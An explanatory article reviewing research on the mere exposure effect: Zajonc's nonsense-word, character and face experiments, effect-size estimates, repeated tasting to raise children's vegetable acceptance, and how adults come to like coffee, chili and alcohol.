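# How repeated exposure creates liking for foods, music, people, brands and ideas

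## What is mere exposure, and how is it tested?

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking for something after repeated contact with it, when the contact brings no reward and nobody gives a reason to like the thing. Psychologists have found it with nonsense words, drawings, faces, melodies and foods. If contact alone can create liking, people's tastes depend partly on how often parents serve spinach, how often radio stations play a song, and what recommendation software shows them.

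The idea that repeated exposure creates liking dates back to at least 1876, when Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, wrote about it. Edward Titchener's 1910 textbook described a "glow of warmth" in the presence of something familiar. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, introduced the name and the usual way of testing the idea. He defined mere exposure as "a condition which just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception". A stimulus is whatever an experimenter shows, plays or gives people to taste. Zajonc hypothesized that repeating this condition is sufficient to improve a person's attitude to the stimulus, though he never denied that rewards, arguments and pleasant company can improve attitudes too.

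### What "mere" leaves out

Most repeated exposure in ordinary life comes with something else that could also affect liking. Zajonc noted that advertisers had long believed in the power of exposure but seldom relied on it alone, and they put the product next to something attractive. The resulting liking may come from evaluative conditioning, a change in how much people like one thing because it appeared together with another that they already like or dislike. People who drink coffee taste it and then feel the caffeine, so they may come to like it through flavour-nutrient learning, in which people come to like a flavour because calories or a drug effect follow it. A leaflet on the benefits of broccoli works by argument, even when people receive it many times. Neighbours who grow fond of each other have usually talked, cooperated and done each other favours, so their friendship is poor evidence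 about the effect of just seeing a face.

In *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974) separated the effects of exposure and conditioning in an experiment. They showed 96 women students photographs of Chinese men from a 1936 *Who's Who*, some once and others up to 25 times. Half the students heard beforehand that the men were famous scholars and scientists, and the other half heard that they had committed serious crimes. Within each half, some students only looked at the faces, while others also heard a field of study or a crime, such as botany or arson, each time a face appeared.

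The criminal label lowered the ratings overall, but students who only looked at the supposed criminals still rated them more favourably the more often they had seen them. This rise disappeared only when a crime accompanied every showing, and on the goodness and honesty scales, ratings then fell with more showings. A repeated pairing can therefore cancel the effect of exposure, so an experimenter who wants to measure that effect has to keep such pairings out.

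### Why word counts were not enough

Zajonc began his case with counts of words in print. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In 126 pairs, the favoured word was also the more common one. In a count of about 4.5 million words, "good" appeared 5,122 times and "bad" 1,001 times. He found the same pattern with vegetables. Midwestern high-school students rated how much they liked various kinds, and for the seven with farm production figures, the ranking by liking almost matched the ranking by tonnage, with a correlation of 0.96.

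A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things rise and fall together. It is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the match is perfect (negative values mean that one falls as the other rises). It doesn't show which of the two causes the other. Growers may plant many roses because people like roses, as Zajonc pointed out, or people may like roses because they see so many. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965), an earlier version of the paper, made the same point with corn. Americans grow a great deal of it because they like it, while many Europeans shudder at the thought of eating it and rarely see any. Taste and supply probably influence each other.

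The link between how often a word is used and how much people like it can also be explained without any effect of exposure on liking. English seems to have more bad words than good ones, partly because prefixes such as "un-" and "dis-" mostly turn good words into bad ones. When a colleague of Zajonc's had students sort a large sample of adjectives into good and bad, they classed more than twice as many as bad. If people talk about good and bad things equally often, each bad word will then be used less often, on average, than each good one. Zajonc's own figures fit this rather well, because his favoured words were on average 2.3 times as frequent as their opposites, about the same as the ratio of bad to good adjectives in the students' sorting.

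Some of the correlations are harder to explain by saying that liking causes frequency. People prefer the look of the letters that occur most often, but no one thinks "e" is common in English because writers like its shape. Even so, Zajonc accepted that only an experiment could settle whether frequency caused liking or the reverse.

Earlier experiments were loosely controlled. In the 1930s, for instance, Abraham Maslow projected 15 paintings on four successive days. Six days later he mixed them with 15 unfamiliar works by the same painters, and his subjects liked the familiar ones better. Zajonc complained that the experimenter in these early studies was usually the class teacher, who often told the class his own preferences first, and that students called out their opinions in front of each other.

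### The nonsense-word experiment

Zajonc's first experiment used twelve seven-letter nonsense words, including LOKANTA, ZABULON and NANSOMA. He tested 72 people, one at a time, and told them the study was about pronouncing foreign words. They saw each card for about two seconds, heard the experimenter say the word on it, and repeated it aloud. Two of the words came up once, two twice, two five times, two ten times, two 25 times, and two not at all. The 86 cards were in random order.

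Afterwards he told people that the words were Turkish adjectives, each meaning something good or bad. He said that guessing the exact meanings was nearly impossible, so he asked them only to rate each one from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, slightly below the midpoint, while words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61.

This result is hard to dismiss because Zajonc showed each word at different frequencies to different people. He split the 72 people into six groups of twelve and rotated the words between them, so that LOKANTA came up 25 times for one group, ten times for another and never for a third. Psychologists call this counterbalancing. It matters because some words sound nicer than others, and the ones that were easier to pronounce tended to get better ratings. Suppose everybody finds LOKANTA half a point nicer than the rest. If it always came up 25 times,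 that half point would look like an effect of repetition. With the rotation, the preference for LOKANTA raises the average for every frequency by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Johnson, Thomson and Frincke did not rotate the words in their 1960 experiment. Everyone saw "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once, so nobody can separate the effect of repetition from the appeal of the word. The researchers also collected ratings both before and after the training, which gave every word an extra showing. Zajonc did not need the earlier ratings because rotation let him compare the same word across groups.

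It also let him check each word separately, by comparing its average among people who had seen it 5, 10 or 25 times with its average among people who had seen it twice, once or never. All twelve words had a higher average among the people who had seen them more often. The chance of that happening by luck alone is about 1 in 4,000, the same as a coin landing heads twelve times in a row.

### Characters and faces

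The first experiment had an obvious weakness. People said the words aloud, so the words that came up often also became easier to say, and people may have been rating that ease. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which his subjects could not pronounce even silently. They only had to pay close attention. In a third version, he showed University of Michigan students yearbook photographs of men graduating from Michigan State University, under the pretext of studying visual memory.

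| What people saw | What they rated | Average after 0 showings | Average after 25 showings | Items showing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words, spoken aloud | Goodness of the guessed meaning | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | Goodness of the guessed meaning | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men's faces | How much they might like the man | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

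The photographs gave the least clear-cut result, but they tested liking most directly. In the other two versions, people guessed at a meaning, so we have to assume that guessing a good meaning reflects liking. Zajonc also conceded that using characters had not eliminated every kind of learning, since people recognise a character more easily after seeing it repeatedly.

Later researchers have kept the basic plan of showing some things more often than others, varying which ones are frequent from person to person, and then asking for ratings. They have been much less consistent about what people do during the exposures. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) lists studies in which people just watched, memorised the items, searched for them among distractors, sorted them into categories, or did sums while melodies played in the background. In one of Kirby's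 own experiments, students saw eight letters equally often but had to keep four of them in mind throughout. When they were later asked to choose the more attractive letter from each of a series of pairs, they favoured the four they had rehearsed, so something other than the number of showings had made the difference. If people work harder on the frequent items than on the rare ones, an experiment therefore no longer measures the effect of exposure alone.

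### Why the first few showings count most

When Zajonc plotted the ratings against the number of showings, the line rose steeply and then flattened. The line was close to straight when he plotted the ratings against the logarithm of that number. Equal ratios are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 showings to 20 adds about as much liking as going from 20 to 40. Each extra showing therefore adds less the more showings a person has already had.

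The logarithm of zero does not exist, and Zajonc and colleagues got round this in 1974 by adding one to the number of showings. The rule then reads

rating = a + b × log(n + 1),

where n is the number of showings, a is the rating of something wholly new, and b sets how fast liking grows. A curve of this form through the two averages for the nonsense words (2.56 at the start, 3.61 after 25 showings) has b at about 0.74, with logarithms to base 10. It puts the rating at 2.78 after one showing, 3.14 after five and 3.33 after ten. These in-between values are calculated from the formula and are not Zajonc's measurements, but they give the idea. The first showing adds 0.22 of a point. The last fifteen together add 0.28.

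The researchers Amster and Glasman repeated ordinary English words up to ten times and found no change in how people rated them. This apparent failure did not surprise Zajonc, because people already knew the words well. On the curve above, ten more encounters with a word someone has already met a thousand times add only about 0.003 of a point, compared with 0.77 for the first ten encounters with a new word. Mere exposure should therefore increase liking most for things that are new to a person.

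Zajonc suspected that the logarithmic relationship between exposure and liking might not hold at higher frequencies. A logarithmic curve rises more and more slowly but never falls, whereas later work has found that liking often falls after enough repetition.

### How large is the effect?

In 1989 Robert Bornstein published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper. The average correlation between how often people met something and how much they liked it was r = 0.26. This means that exposure accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking (the square of 0.26). The rest comes from other factors, including the thing itself and the person's taste.

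Researchers also express effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores around their average. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An r of 0.26 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.54 when the two groups are of equal size. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating of a familiar item will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new item about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A person would have trouble noticing this difference in their own preferences.

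Other influences can easily outweigh the effect of exposure. In the 1974 experiment, the students also rated one practice photograph, of a white American student they had never seen before. They liked him better than any of the Chinese men, including those they had seen 25 times labelled as distinguished scientists. Zajonc and colleagues suggested that the reason was either prejudice or relief from boredom.

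The 0.26 figure may also be too high for some settings. Kirby counts several published failures to find the effect and suspects that more went unpublished, which would inflate any average of published results. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described one such failure with photographs of faces. Repetition did not increase liking, even after the researchers excluded people who had probably not been paying attention. The same people did prefer younger faces to older ones, so their ratings were sensitive enough to detect a preference.

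The largest samples come from *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, in which Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues ran three online experiments with 3,623 volunteers. Two experiments used a pair of nonsense words, one of them LOKANTA, which Zajonc had used, and the third used invented food brands. People rated the more frequent word 0.13 points higher on a nine-point scale. Relative to how much that difference varied from person to person, the effect was 0.07 for the words and 0.05 for the brands. At 0.07, about 53 people in 100 would lean towards the word they had seen more often. A sorting task that infers liking from reaction times gave somewhat larger but still small effects for the words, 0.15 and 0.18.

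The online version was a weaker treatment than Zajonc's, with two or three items instead of twelve and at most twelve showings of one second each. That may explain some of the gap, and the selective publication that Kirby suspects may explain some too, but the figures don't separate the two. The effect appears in both kinds of study, but the r of 0.26 comes from experiments published between 1968 and 1987, and it would be rash to expect an effect that large from a few brief views of a name on a screen.

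## Does repeated tasting make children like vegetables they first refused?

Children often come to like a vegetable they first refused after adults give them small tastes of it, usually eight to ten times. The average gain is modest, and some children never respond. Most controlled trials last only a few weeks or months. Vegetables are a harder test of mere exposure than Zajonc's nonsense words and photographs, because the child has to agree to taste the food.

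### Why young children refuse new foods

Food neophobia is a reluctance to taste unfamiliar foods. *Prevalence of Feeding Problems in Children and Associated Factors* reports that infants under about 18 months readily accept new foods. Neophobia appears at around 20 to 24 months and peaks between the ages of two and six. It can last until about 11 but usually disappears in the teens, according to *Food Neophobia in Children Aged 1–6 Years* (2024). In *Rejection of Known and Previously Accepted Foods During Early Childhood*, Brown and Harris found from a questionnaire for parents that young children also reject foods they used to eat, especially vegetables, and do so less often after 30 months.

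The usual explanation for children's wariness of new foods is that it kept early humans away from poisonous berries and spoiled meat. If so, children should accept a food after eating it without harm. Rats stop distrusting a new food after one safe taste, but children need several.

Many tasting experiments use babies too young to be wary of new foods, so success with a seven-month-old is weak evidence that repeated tasting will work on a three-year-old.

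### Looking and tasting

In 1982 the psychologists Leann Birch and Diane Marlin gave small groups of two-year-olds tastes of unfamiliar cheeses and fruits. The children tasted some foods a couple of times and others up to 20 times, then chose between pairs of them. They tended to prefer the ones they had tasted more often. The method was similar to one Zajonc had used with words.

A child who tastes a food also sees and smells it, so any of these could have produced the preference. In *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?*, Birch, McPhee and colleagues (1987) separated the effects of looking and tasting in children aged 23 to 69 months. The children tasted some new foods and only looked at and smelled others. They then made one set of choices by looking at the foods and another by tasting them. Birch and colleagues concluded that parents can't make a child like the taste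 of an unfamiliar food just by repeatedly putting it on the table. Looking may still help children take a first bite, since later researchers found that picture books about a vegetable made children more willing to try it.

### Vegetables that parents had given up on

Most parents soon stop offering a vegetable their child dislikes. *The Lasting Influences of Early Food-Related Variety Experience* (Maier-Nöth, Schaal and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the parts of Germany and France where the study followed up children, 85 per cent of mothers offered a disliked vegetable at no more than three further meals.

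In *Effects of repeated exposure on acceptance of initially disliked vegetables* (2007), Maier and colleagues tested what happens when mothers keep serving a vegetable their infant dislikes. They asked 70 mothers of infants about seven months old to name a vegetable purée that the infant disliked and that they would normally not offer again. The 49 who could name one served it every other day for 16 days, with carrot purée, which the infants liked, on the days between. At the first serving, the infants ate 39 g of the disliked purée on average and 164 g of carrot. By the eighth serving, they ate 174 g of the disliked purée and 186 g of carrot. The mothers' ratings of how much their infants liked the purées changed in much the same way.

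No group of infants went without the extra servings, so some of the change may have had other causes. Babies of this age are still learning to eat from a spoon and may eat more as they improve. Mothers also picked the vegetable after a few bad meals, and later meals may have gone better anyway. But intake of carrot rose by only 22 g, so a general improvement in eating probably explains a small part of the change.

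In *Increasing children's acceptance of vegetables* (2003), Wardle and colleagues randomly assigned 156 parents of children aged two to six to one of three groups. The first group gave their child a daily taste of a disliked vegetable, the second received only information, and the third carried on as usual. Maier-Nöth and colleagues write that the two weeks of daily tasting markedly increased both liking and consumption. The children were at the peak age for neophobia and their parents ran the tastings at home, so the result is a better guide to family life than a trial with babies.

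### Plain, sweetened or enriched

A child might come to like a vegetable purée because it tastes sweet, or because the child learns to associate its flavour with calories from the vegetable or added ingredients (flavour-nutrient learning), rather than because of repeated tasting itself. In *Repetition counts*, Caton, Ahern and colleagues (2012) compared these possibilities using artichoke, which few British children had ever eaten. They gave 72 nursery children aged 9 to 38 months ten pots each of artichoke purée. One group got a basic recipe, another got a version with more sugar, and the third got a version with sunflower oil that had three times as many calories as the basic recipe.

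Before and after the ten pots, each child could eat up to two pots of the basic artichoke purée. Average intake rose by 69 g, from about 39 g, and the gain was still there five weeks later. Intake rose equally in all three groups, so extra sugar and extra calories had added nothing to the effect of repetition, though even the basic recipe contained a little of both. Intake of carrot also rose by 29 g, although the children had not been eating it in the sessions. Some of the gain in artichoke may therefore have come from growing used to the experimenters and the routine.

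*How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a Danish trial by Hausner and colleagues that had a similar design, but its results varied more between versions of the purée. Repeated servings of plain artichoke purée raised intake of the plain purée most, both straight afterwards and six months later. Children who were served the sweet version ate more of that version. Repeated servings of the version with added energy did not increase intake.

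Children can learn to like a flavour that comes with calories. In an American study in the same review, 20 children aged two to five ate yoghurts with unfamiliar flavours, some high in fat and others low, and came to prefer the flavours of the high-fat ones. This kind of learning may fail with vegetables because children don't eat enough to feel the effect. When another team added calories to vegetable juice, the children disliked the juice and drank too little to feel the effect.

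### How large the gain is

Three reviews have pooled the results of many such trials. *Repeated exposure and conditioning strategies for increasing vegetable liking and intake* (Appleton, Hemingway and colleagues, 2018) analysed liking and intake separately, mostly in infants and children. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of strategies to increase vegetable consumption* (Nekitsing, Blundell-Birtill and colleagues, 2018) covered only intake, in children aged two to five. The most recent and strictest review, *Interventions for increasing fruit and vegetable consumption* (2024), comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and included only randomised trials with children aged five and under. The effect sizes below can be read like d.

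| Review | Outcome | Effect size | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleton and colleagues | Liking | 0.35 | 0.6 points on a nine-point scale |
| Appleton and colleagues | Intake | 0.23 | 10 g |
| Nekitsing and colleagues | Intake | 0.57 | 67 g in the four trials with suitable measurements |
| Cochrane | Intake | 0.44 | 15.5 g |

The Cochrane figure is well under half the 40 g British portion for a preschool child. It covers 15 trials of what the reviewers call child-feeding practices, mainly repeated tasting, and they have moderate confidence in it. The much larger 67 g figure seems to be the rise from the start of a trial to the end, without subtracting any rise that would have happened anyway. In Caton's trial, subtracting the extra carrot the children ate reduces the gain from 69 g to 40 g.

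These averages could be too high for several reasons. Nekitsing and colleagues found signs that small trials with poor results had gone unpublished. When they estimated the missing results, the average effect across all the strategies they reviewed fell from 0.40 to 0.31. The Cochrane reviewers, whose 53 trials covered a wider range of methods, judged 44 of them to have a high risk of bias. Appleton and colleagues found no reliable gain in studies that compared a repeated vegetable with a different one in the same child, although in many of those studies the child already liked the other vegetable.

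Liking and intake don't always change together. A child may eat more of a food because it no longer seems dangerous, or because lunch is late, without enjoying it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* (2025) studied American preschools that put target fruits and vegetables on the menu twice a week for eight months. The children became more willing to try three of the nine foods (turnip, rutabaga and beet) than children at a comparison centre, but they did not like any of the vegetables more. Liking can also outlast the extra eating, as it did in a trial with stickers and praise described further on.

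### How many tastings it takes

Children in Caton's trial ate significantly more by the fifth pot than at the first, and intake then levelled off. The pot size may partly explain the levelling, because each pot held only 100 g and some children emptied theirs almost every time. When offered two pots at the end, children ate about 108 g on average, more than a single pot could hold.

Nekitsing and colleagues compared ten trials and found larger effects in those that offered more tastings. Effect size rose by about 0.035 with each extra tasting, and a medium effect of 0.5 took roughly eight to ten tastings. The number of tastings wasn't randomly assigned across trials, which also differed in vegetables, ages and settings, so those differences may explain part of the trend. Still, the estimate agrees with the eight servings in Maier's study, which suggests that parents who stop after three tastings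 are stopping too soon for most children.

### Children and vegetables that don't respond

In Maier's study and a matching one in France, more than 80 per cent of infants ended up eating and liking the disliked vegetable as much as a liked one, but up to one in five did not. *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life* (Caton and colleagues, 2014), which combined artichoke trials with 332 children from three countries, reported a similar figure. It classed 16 per cent as non-eaters, who were still eating less than 10 g by the fifth serving, and 40 per cent as learners, whose intake climbed. The rest either ate nearly everything from the start or followed no clear pattern.

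The non-eaters tended to be older and fussier. This limits the method's usefulness, since these are the children whose parents most want help, and a child who won't take a first taste gets no exposure to the taste. The average gain of 15 g also doesn't describe a typical child, because some children gain a lot and others gain nothing.

The effect of repeated tasting also depends on the vegetable. FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposure increases kids' liking of some unfamiliar vegetables* (2018) describes a Dutch childcare trial in which repeated tasting had no effect on courgette. The researchers suspected that courgette was too bland, and parents already offered it at home slightly more often than the other vegetables. Repeated tasting may also work less well for very bitter vegetables. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* discusses a study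 in which tasting alone worked for cauliflower but not for Brussels sprouts. The experimenters had not measured how much the children ate beforehand, so they could have missed a small improvement.

Liking has less room to grow when a vegetable is already familiar, as Zajonc's logarithmic curve would predict, and too much repetition may even put children off. *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* (2025) reports on 16 activities that used the same four familiar vegetables over ten months. The children's liking for the vegetables fell, and their teachers thought the children were tired of the repetition.

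### How long it lasts and whether it spreads

Appleton and colleagues found that the gains in liking and intake had shrunk only slightly about six weeks after the tastings ended. A few trials have followed children for longer, including a British one in which nurseries served mooli, a white radish, as a weekly snack for ten weeks. Children were still eating more of it at 24 and 36 weeks.

Maier-Nöth and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, tracking the infants whose mothers had kept offering the disliked purée. At 15 months, 79 per cent of those still given the vegetable ate and liked it. At three years the figure was 73 per cent. At six, 49 children tasted it in a laboratory, and 28 (57 per cent) gave it a good score. Many families had dropped out by then, and there was still no comparison group. Plenty of children who hate spinach purée at seven months presumably like spinach at six without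 any special effort from their parents, and nobody knows how many of the 28 would have done so.

Repeatedly tasting some foods can help children accept others, but only within limits. In *Variety is the spice of life*, eight days of eating pears made infants eat more pears but not more green beans, while eight days of varied vegetables made them accept green beans, carrots and spinach better. Appleton and colleagues pooled the evidence and similarly found that children who had repeatedly tasted several vegetables then ate more of a completely new one, but the benefit was no longer statistically detectable at the longest follow-ups.

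Maier-Nöth and colleagues report a much more durable effect of variety. Early in weaning, one group of infants ate artichoke, green bean and pumpkin purées for three days each. Another group ate the same three purées but switched to a different one every day. Six years later, children from the daily-change group ate 14 g of new vegetables in the laboratory, compared with 4 g in the other group. Both groups had tasted each purée three times, so the difference would have to come from the order of those nine meals. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Questionnaires at 15 months and three years had found no reliable effect of variety on how many vegetables the children liked, only 75 of the original 147 children remained at age six, and the lead researcher worked for Nestlé, which sells baby food.

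### Flavours before the first solid food

Babies taste flavours from their mother's diet before weaning, because these pass into amniotic fluid and breast milk. In 2001 Julie Mennella and colleagues tested whether infants learn from this. Some women drank carrot juice late in pregnancy, others drank it in the first months of breastfeeding, and a third group drank only water. The infants later ate plain cereal and cereal made with carrot juice. Those who had tasted carrot in the womb or in milk made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one. This is a small change in expression, but the researchers controlled which infants were exposed to the flavour.

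Evidence about longer-lasting effects is weaker. The Nestlé Nutrition Institute's *You are what your parents eat* describes a study in which eight- and nine-year-olds who had been exposed to garlic before birth ate a higher proportion of garlic-flavoured potato than other children, but eight years of family meals may also have influenced their tastes. In the study by Maier-Nöth and colleagues, six-year-olds who had been breastfed ate 9 g of new vegetables, while those who had been fed formula ate 5 g. Breast milk varies in flavour and formula does not, which could explain the difference, but mothers who breastfeed may also feed their children differently later.

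### Pressure and rewards

Parents who insist on eight tastings from an unwilling child may make the child eat less. In 2006 Amy Galloway and colleagues served preschool children two soups over several weeks and urged them to finish only one. The children ate more of the other soup and complained about it far less. Surveys of families can't show whether pressure causes refusal, because parents may push hardest when a child already refuses to eat. Teaching parents to feed more responsively may not be enough to raise intake. *Sowing the Seeds of Taste?* (2025) reanalysed a Dutch trial with 246 infants in which half the mothers got video feedback on sensitive feeding. The feedback had no significant effect on how many vegetables their children ate.

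Rewards are more contested. Critics argue that a child who gets a prize for eating something will conclude that it must be unpleasant. In a 1984 experiment that supports this view, Birch, Marlin and a colleague rewarded preschool children for drinking an unfamiliar milk drink, and the children then liked it less. Defenders reply that a child who already hates a vegetable has no enjoyment to lose, and that a sticker may persuade the child to taste it often enough to start liking it.

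The Tiny Tastes trial, which *Eating Veggies Is Fun!* summarises, tested this with children aged four to six. Each child tasted a moderately disliked vegetable 12 times over three weeks and received a sticker, praise or no reward. Liking rose more in all three groups than among children who had no tastings, without significant differences between the three, and the gain held for three months. Nekitsing and colleagues note, however, that in the group without rewards the increase in intake was still there after one month but had gone by three. Earlier Cochrane reviewers concluded that repeated tasting works with a reward, but that the effect doesn't last without one.

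Nekitsing and colleagues disagree, partly because that conclusion rested on two studies and partly because the unrewarded children may have tasted the vegetable fewer times. Appleton and colleagues recommend rewards and estimate that they add about 9 g of intake over tasting alone. But three of their seven comparisons were between rewarded tasting and no planned tasting, so some of the 9 g may come from the tasting itself.

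The evidence supports offering a small non-food prize, such as a sticker, when a child refuses even to try a vegetable, though most of these trials lasted no more than three months. It doesn't support rewarding a child who will taste the vegetable anyway. Trials that give a sticker with every bite also can't measure the effect of exposure alone.

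## How do adults come to enjoy coffee, beer and chili?

People are born disliking the bitterness of coffee and beer and the burn of chili. The dislike of bitterness protects them, since many poisons are bitter. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chili hot, activates TRPV1, a receptor on pain nerves that also detects heat, which is why a cold salsa can feel hot. Yet Rozin, Guillot and colleagues report in *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (2013) that well over two billion adults enjoy the burn. Repeated tasting helps many children accept vegetables they first refused, but it only partly explains these adult tastes, and it may explain little of the liking for coffee.

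Many adults never come to enjoy coffee, beer or chili. Rozin and colleagues asked 243 American students and 147 adults recruited online to rate how much they liked various things, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as they liked anything).

| What people rated | Students who gave more than 50 | Online adults who gave more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The burn of spicy food in the mouth | 43% | 42% |
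| Beer | 51% | 41% |
| Scotch | 33% | 20% |
| Unsweetened coffee | 31% | 26% |

Many people who drink coffee also avoid its full bitterness. In *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods*, Cornelis and van Dam (2021) found that only 13 per cent of 70,517 British coffee drinkers took it black. Among American health professionals, the figure was 35 per cent for women and 48 per cent for men. Someone who drinks only lattes may like coffee without having come to like bitterness.

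### Repetition by itself

In the best direct test of repetition, *Does exposure enhance liking for the chilli burn?*, Stevenson and Yeomans (1995) served people a two-course meal with capsaicin in the second course. The volunteers did not normally eat chili but had no strong feelings against it, according to The Independent's *Ivory towers*. Their liking for the burn rose steadily between the first meal and the fifth. Their liking for the mild first course and for the food that carried the chili didn't change significantly. A second experiment with the stronger of the two capsaicin doses gave a similar result.

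The experiments were small. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022), a review of 38 studies, reports 12 volunteers and a week between meals. The exposure was not quite "mere" in Zajonc's sense, because a meal also ends hunger. The volunteers started out neutral, so the result provides little evidence about people who hate chili.

Repeated exposure to chili has much less effect on animals' tastes than on people's. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave some rats chili from birth and added it gradually to the diet of others. Both groups still preferred bland food, according to FoodNavigator's *The thrill of the taste* (2016). Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico regularly eat spicy leftovers without coming to prefer them, though Rozin and a colleague found a few American pets that had come to like irritating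 tastes. The difference between the Mexican dogs and their owners suggests that exposure alone is not enough to make people like chili.

### What the caffeine does

People may come to like coffee through flavour-nutrient learning. A regular coffee drinker wakes up slightly dull after a night without caffeine, and the dullness lifts some time after they taste the coffee. After enough mornings, the flavour may become pleasant because relief has followed it so often. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because the reward is the end of something unpleasant.

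Coffee is a poor drink for testing whether caffeine creates liking, because regular drinkers already have years of history with it. Experimenters therefore use an unfamiliar drink and give caffeine to only some of the volunteers. Rogers, Richardson and Elliman (1995), in *Overnight caffeine abstinence and negative reinforcement of preference for caffeine-containing drinks*, served a new drink at breakfast with or without 70 mg of caffeine, about as much as in a cup of coffee. Moderate caffeine users came to dislike the caffeine-free version relative to the caffeinated one. Caffeine did not affect liking among people who usually consumed little of it.

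Yeomans, Spetch and Rogers (1998), in *Conditioned flavour preference negatively reinforced by caffeine in human volunteers*, separated the effect of caffeine from the effect of withdrawal. After a night without caffeine, 36 moderate users drank a fruit tea at breakfast, with 100 mg of caffeine added for half of them. Over four mornings, liking for the tea rose in those who got caffeine and fell in those who didn't. Two hours after the tea, everyone drank a fruit juice, again with caffeine for half.

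| Caffeine in the breakfast tea | Caffeine in the juice | Liking for the juice over four days |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Rose |
| No | No | Fell |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |
| Yes | No | No significant change |

Caffeine made the juice more likeable only for people in caffeine withdrawal. The bottom row comes closest to a test of repetition alone, because these people were not in withdrawal and the juice gave them no benefit. They did not like the juice more after four tastings. With about nine people in each row, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

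Yeomans, Ripley and Lee (2001), in *No evidence for latent learning of liking for flavours conditioned by caffeine*, found that a caffeinated drink became more pleasant only if people drank it while deprived of caffeine. They also tested whether people who weren't in withdrawal might still learn the link between flavour and caffeine but show a liking only later, when they needed a dose, and found no such delayed liking.

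People will also give up money to avoid caffeine withdrawal. Schuh and Griffiths (1997), in *Caffeine reinforcement*, had volunteers choose between sums of money and either caffeine or a placebo. On average, they gave up $0.38 to get caffeine but $2.51 to avoid having the placebo again. People with worse headaches gave up more.

Caffeine can work this way in ordinary life even when people can't taste it. *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population* reports a randomised trial that compared a lemon soft drink with and without a little caffeine. Trained tasters could not tell the two apart, yet the people who got the caffeinated version liked it more and drank more of it. This result is hard to reconcile with soft-drink makers' defence that caffeine is in cola as a flavouring.

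In a survey described in *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?*, drinkers of coffee, tea and energy drinks all rated taste as an important reason for their choice. They may well enjoy the taste without knowing that caffeine helped them come to like it.

Relief from withdrawal can strengthen a coffee drinker's liking for coffee, but Rogers and colleagues found no effect in people with a low intake, and nobody suffers caffeine withdrawal before they have a caffeine habit. Something else must keep people drinking coffee for the first few weeks.

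The evidence for alcohol is much more indirect. Alcohol supplies calories as well as intoxication, so people could learn to like the flavour of beer through either. The experiment is harder to run than with caffeine because alcohol has a strong taste and burn, and volunteers soon notice its effects. In the survey by Rozin and colleagues, students' liking for beer and scotch had a correlation of 0.50 with disinhibition, a measure of how much people enjoy letting go. This fits the idea that they like the taste because of what the drink does, but it fits equally well with disinhibited students drinking more often. The disinhibition questionnaire also includes items about drinking.

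### Changes in the mouth

A food can also become easier to like because it starts to taste milder. When someone takes one spicy bite straight after another, the burn builds up. If they pause for several minutes, the next bite burns less than before, an effect called desensitisation. Siebert and colleagues write that this can last up to 24 hours, so a curry may seem milder as leftovers at dinner than it did at lunch.

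*Inducible desensitization to capsaicin with repeated low-dose exposure in human volunteers* (2024) tested whether regular exposure has a longer-lasting effect. In the first study, 31 adults rinsed their mouths with weak capsaicin twice a day for about two weeks, while 20 others used a rinse without capsaicin. Only the capsaicin group rated the burn lower afterwards. In the second study, with 45 people, the burn of capsaicin fell by about 20 per cent. The burn of alcohol fell even more, so a chili habit might make spirits easier to drink. The sweetness of sugar and the coolness of menthol stayed the same. The mechanism remains unclear, as the researchers found no sign that the capsaicin receptor gene had become less active, which they had expected.

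The difference in perceived burn between people who already eat a lot of chili and those who don't is much larger than 20 per cent. In a 1985 experiment by Harry Lawless and colleagues, summarised by Siebert and colleagues, chili eaters rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8 on average and non-eaters at 15.0. Years of eating chili may reduce the burn more than two weeks of rinsing does. But people who felt less burn from the start may also be more likely to take up chili, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

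Rozin and colleagues reject desensitisation as an explanation for liking chili, citing a 1981 study by Rozin and two colleagues that measured thresholds, the faintest burn a person can detect. Stevens and Lawless point out that thresholds don't always predict how people respond to stronger doses, and the chili eaters in the 1985 experiment clearly felt less burn from stronger doses. Desensitisation therefore does happen, but this doesn't show that it makes people like chili.

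Most of the evidence on bitterness comes from rodents. *Bitter and Sweet Diets Alter Taste Response and Alcohol Consumption Behavior* reports that mice became less averse to quinine, the bitter compound in tonic water, after drinking water containing it for four weeks. Saliva may be part of the reason. *Innate and acquired tolerance to bitter stimuli in mice* describes work on rats in which quinine increased certain proteins in the saliva, and these proteins weakened the taste nerves' response to quinine but not to salt. Here the sensation itself seems to change, because the signal is weaker before it reaches the brain.

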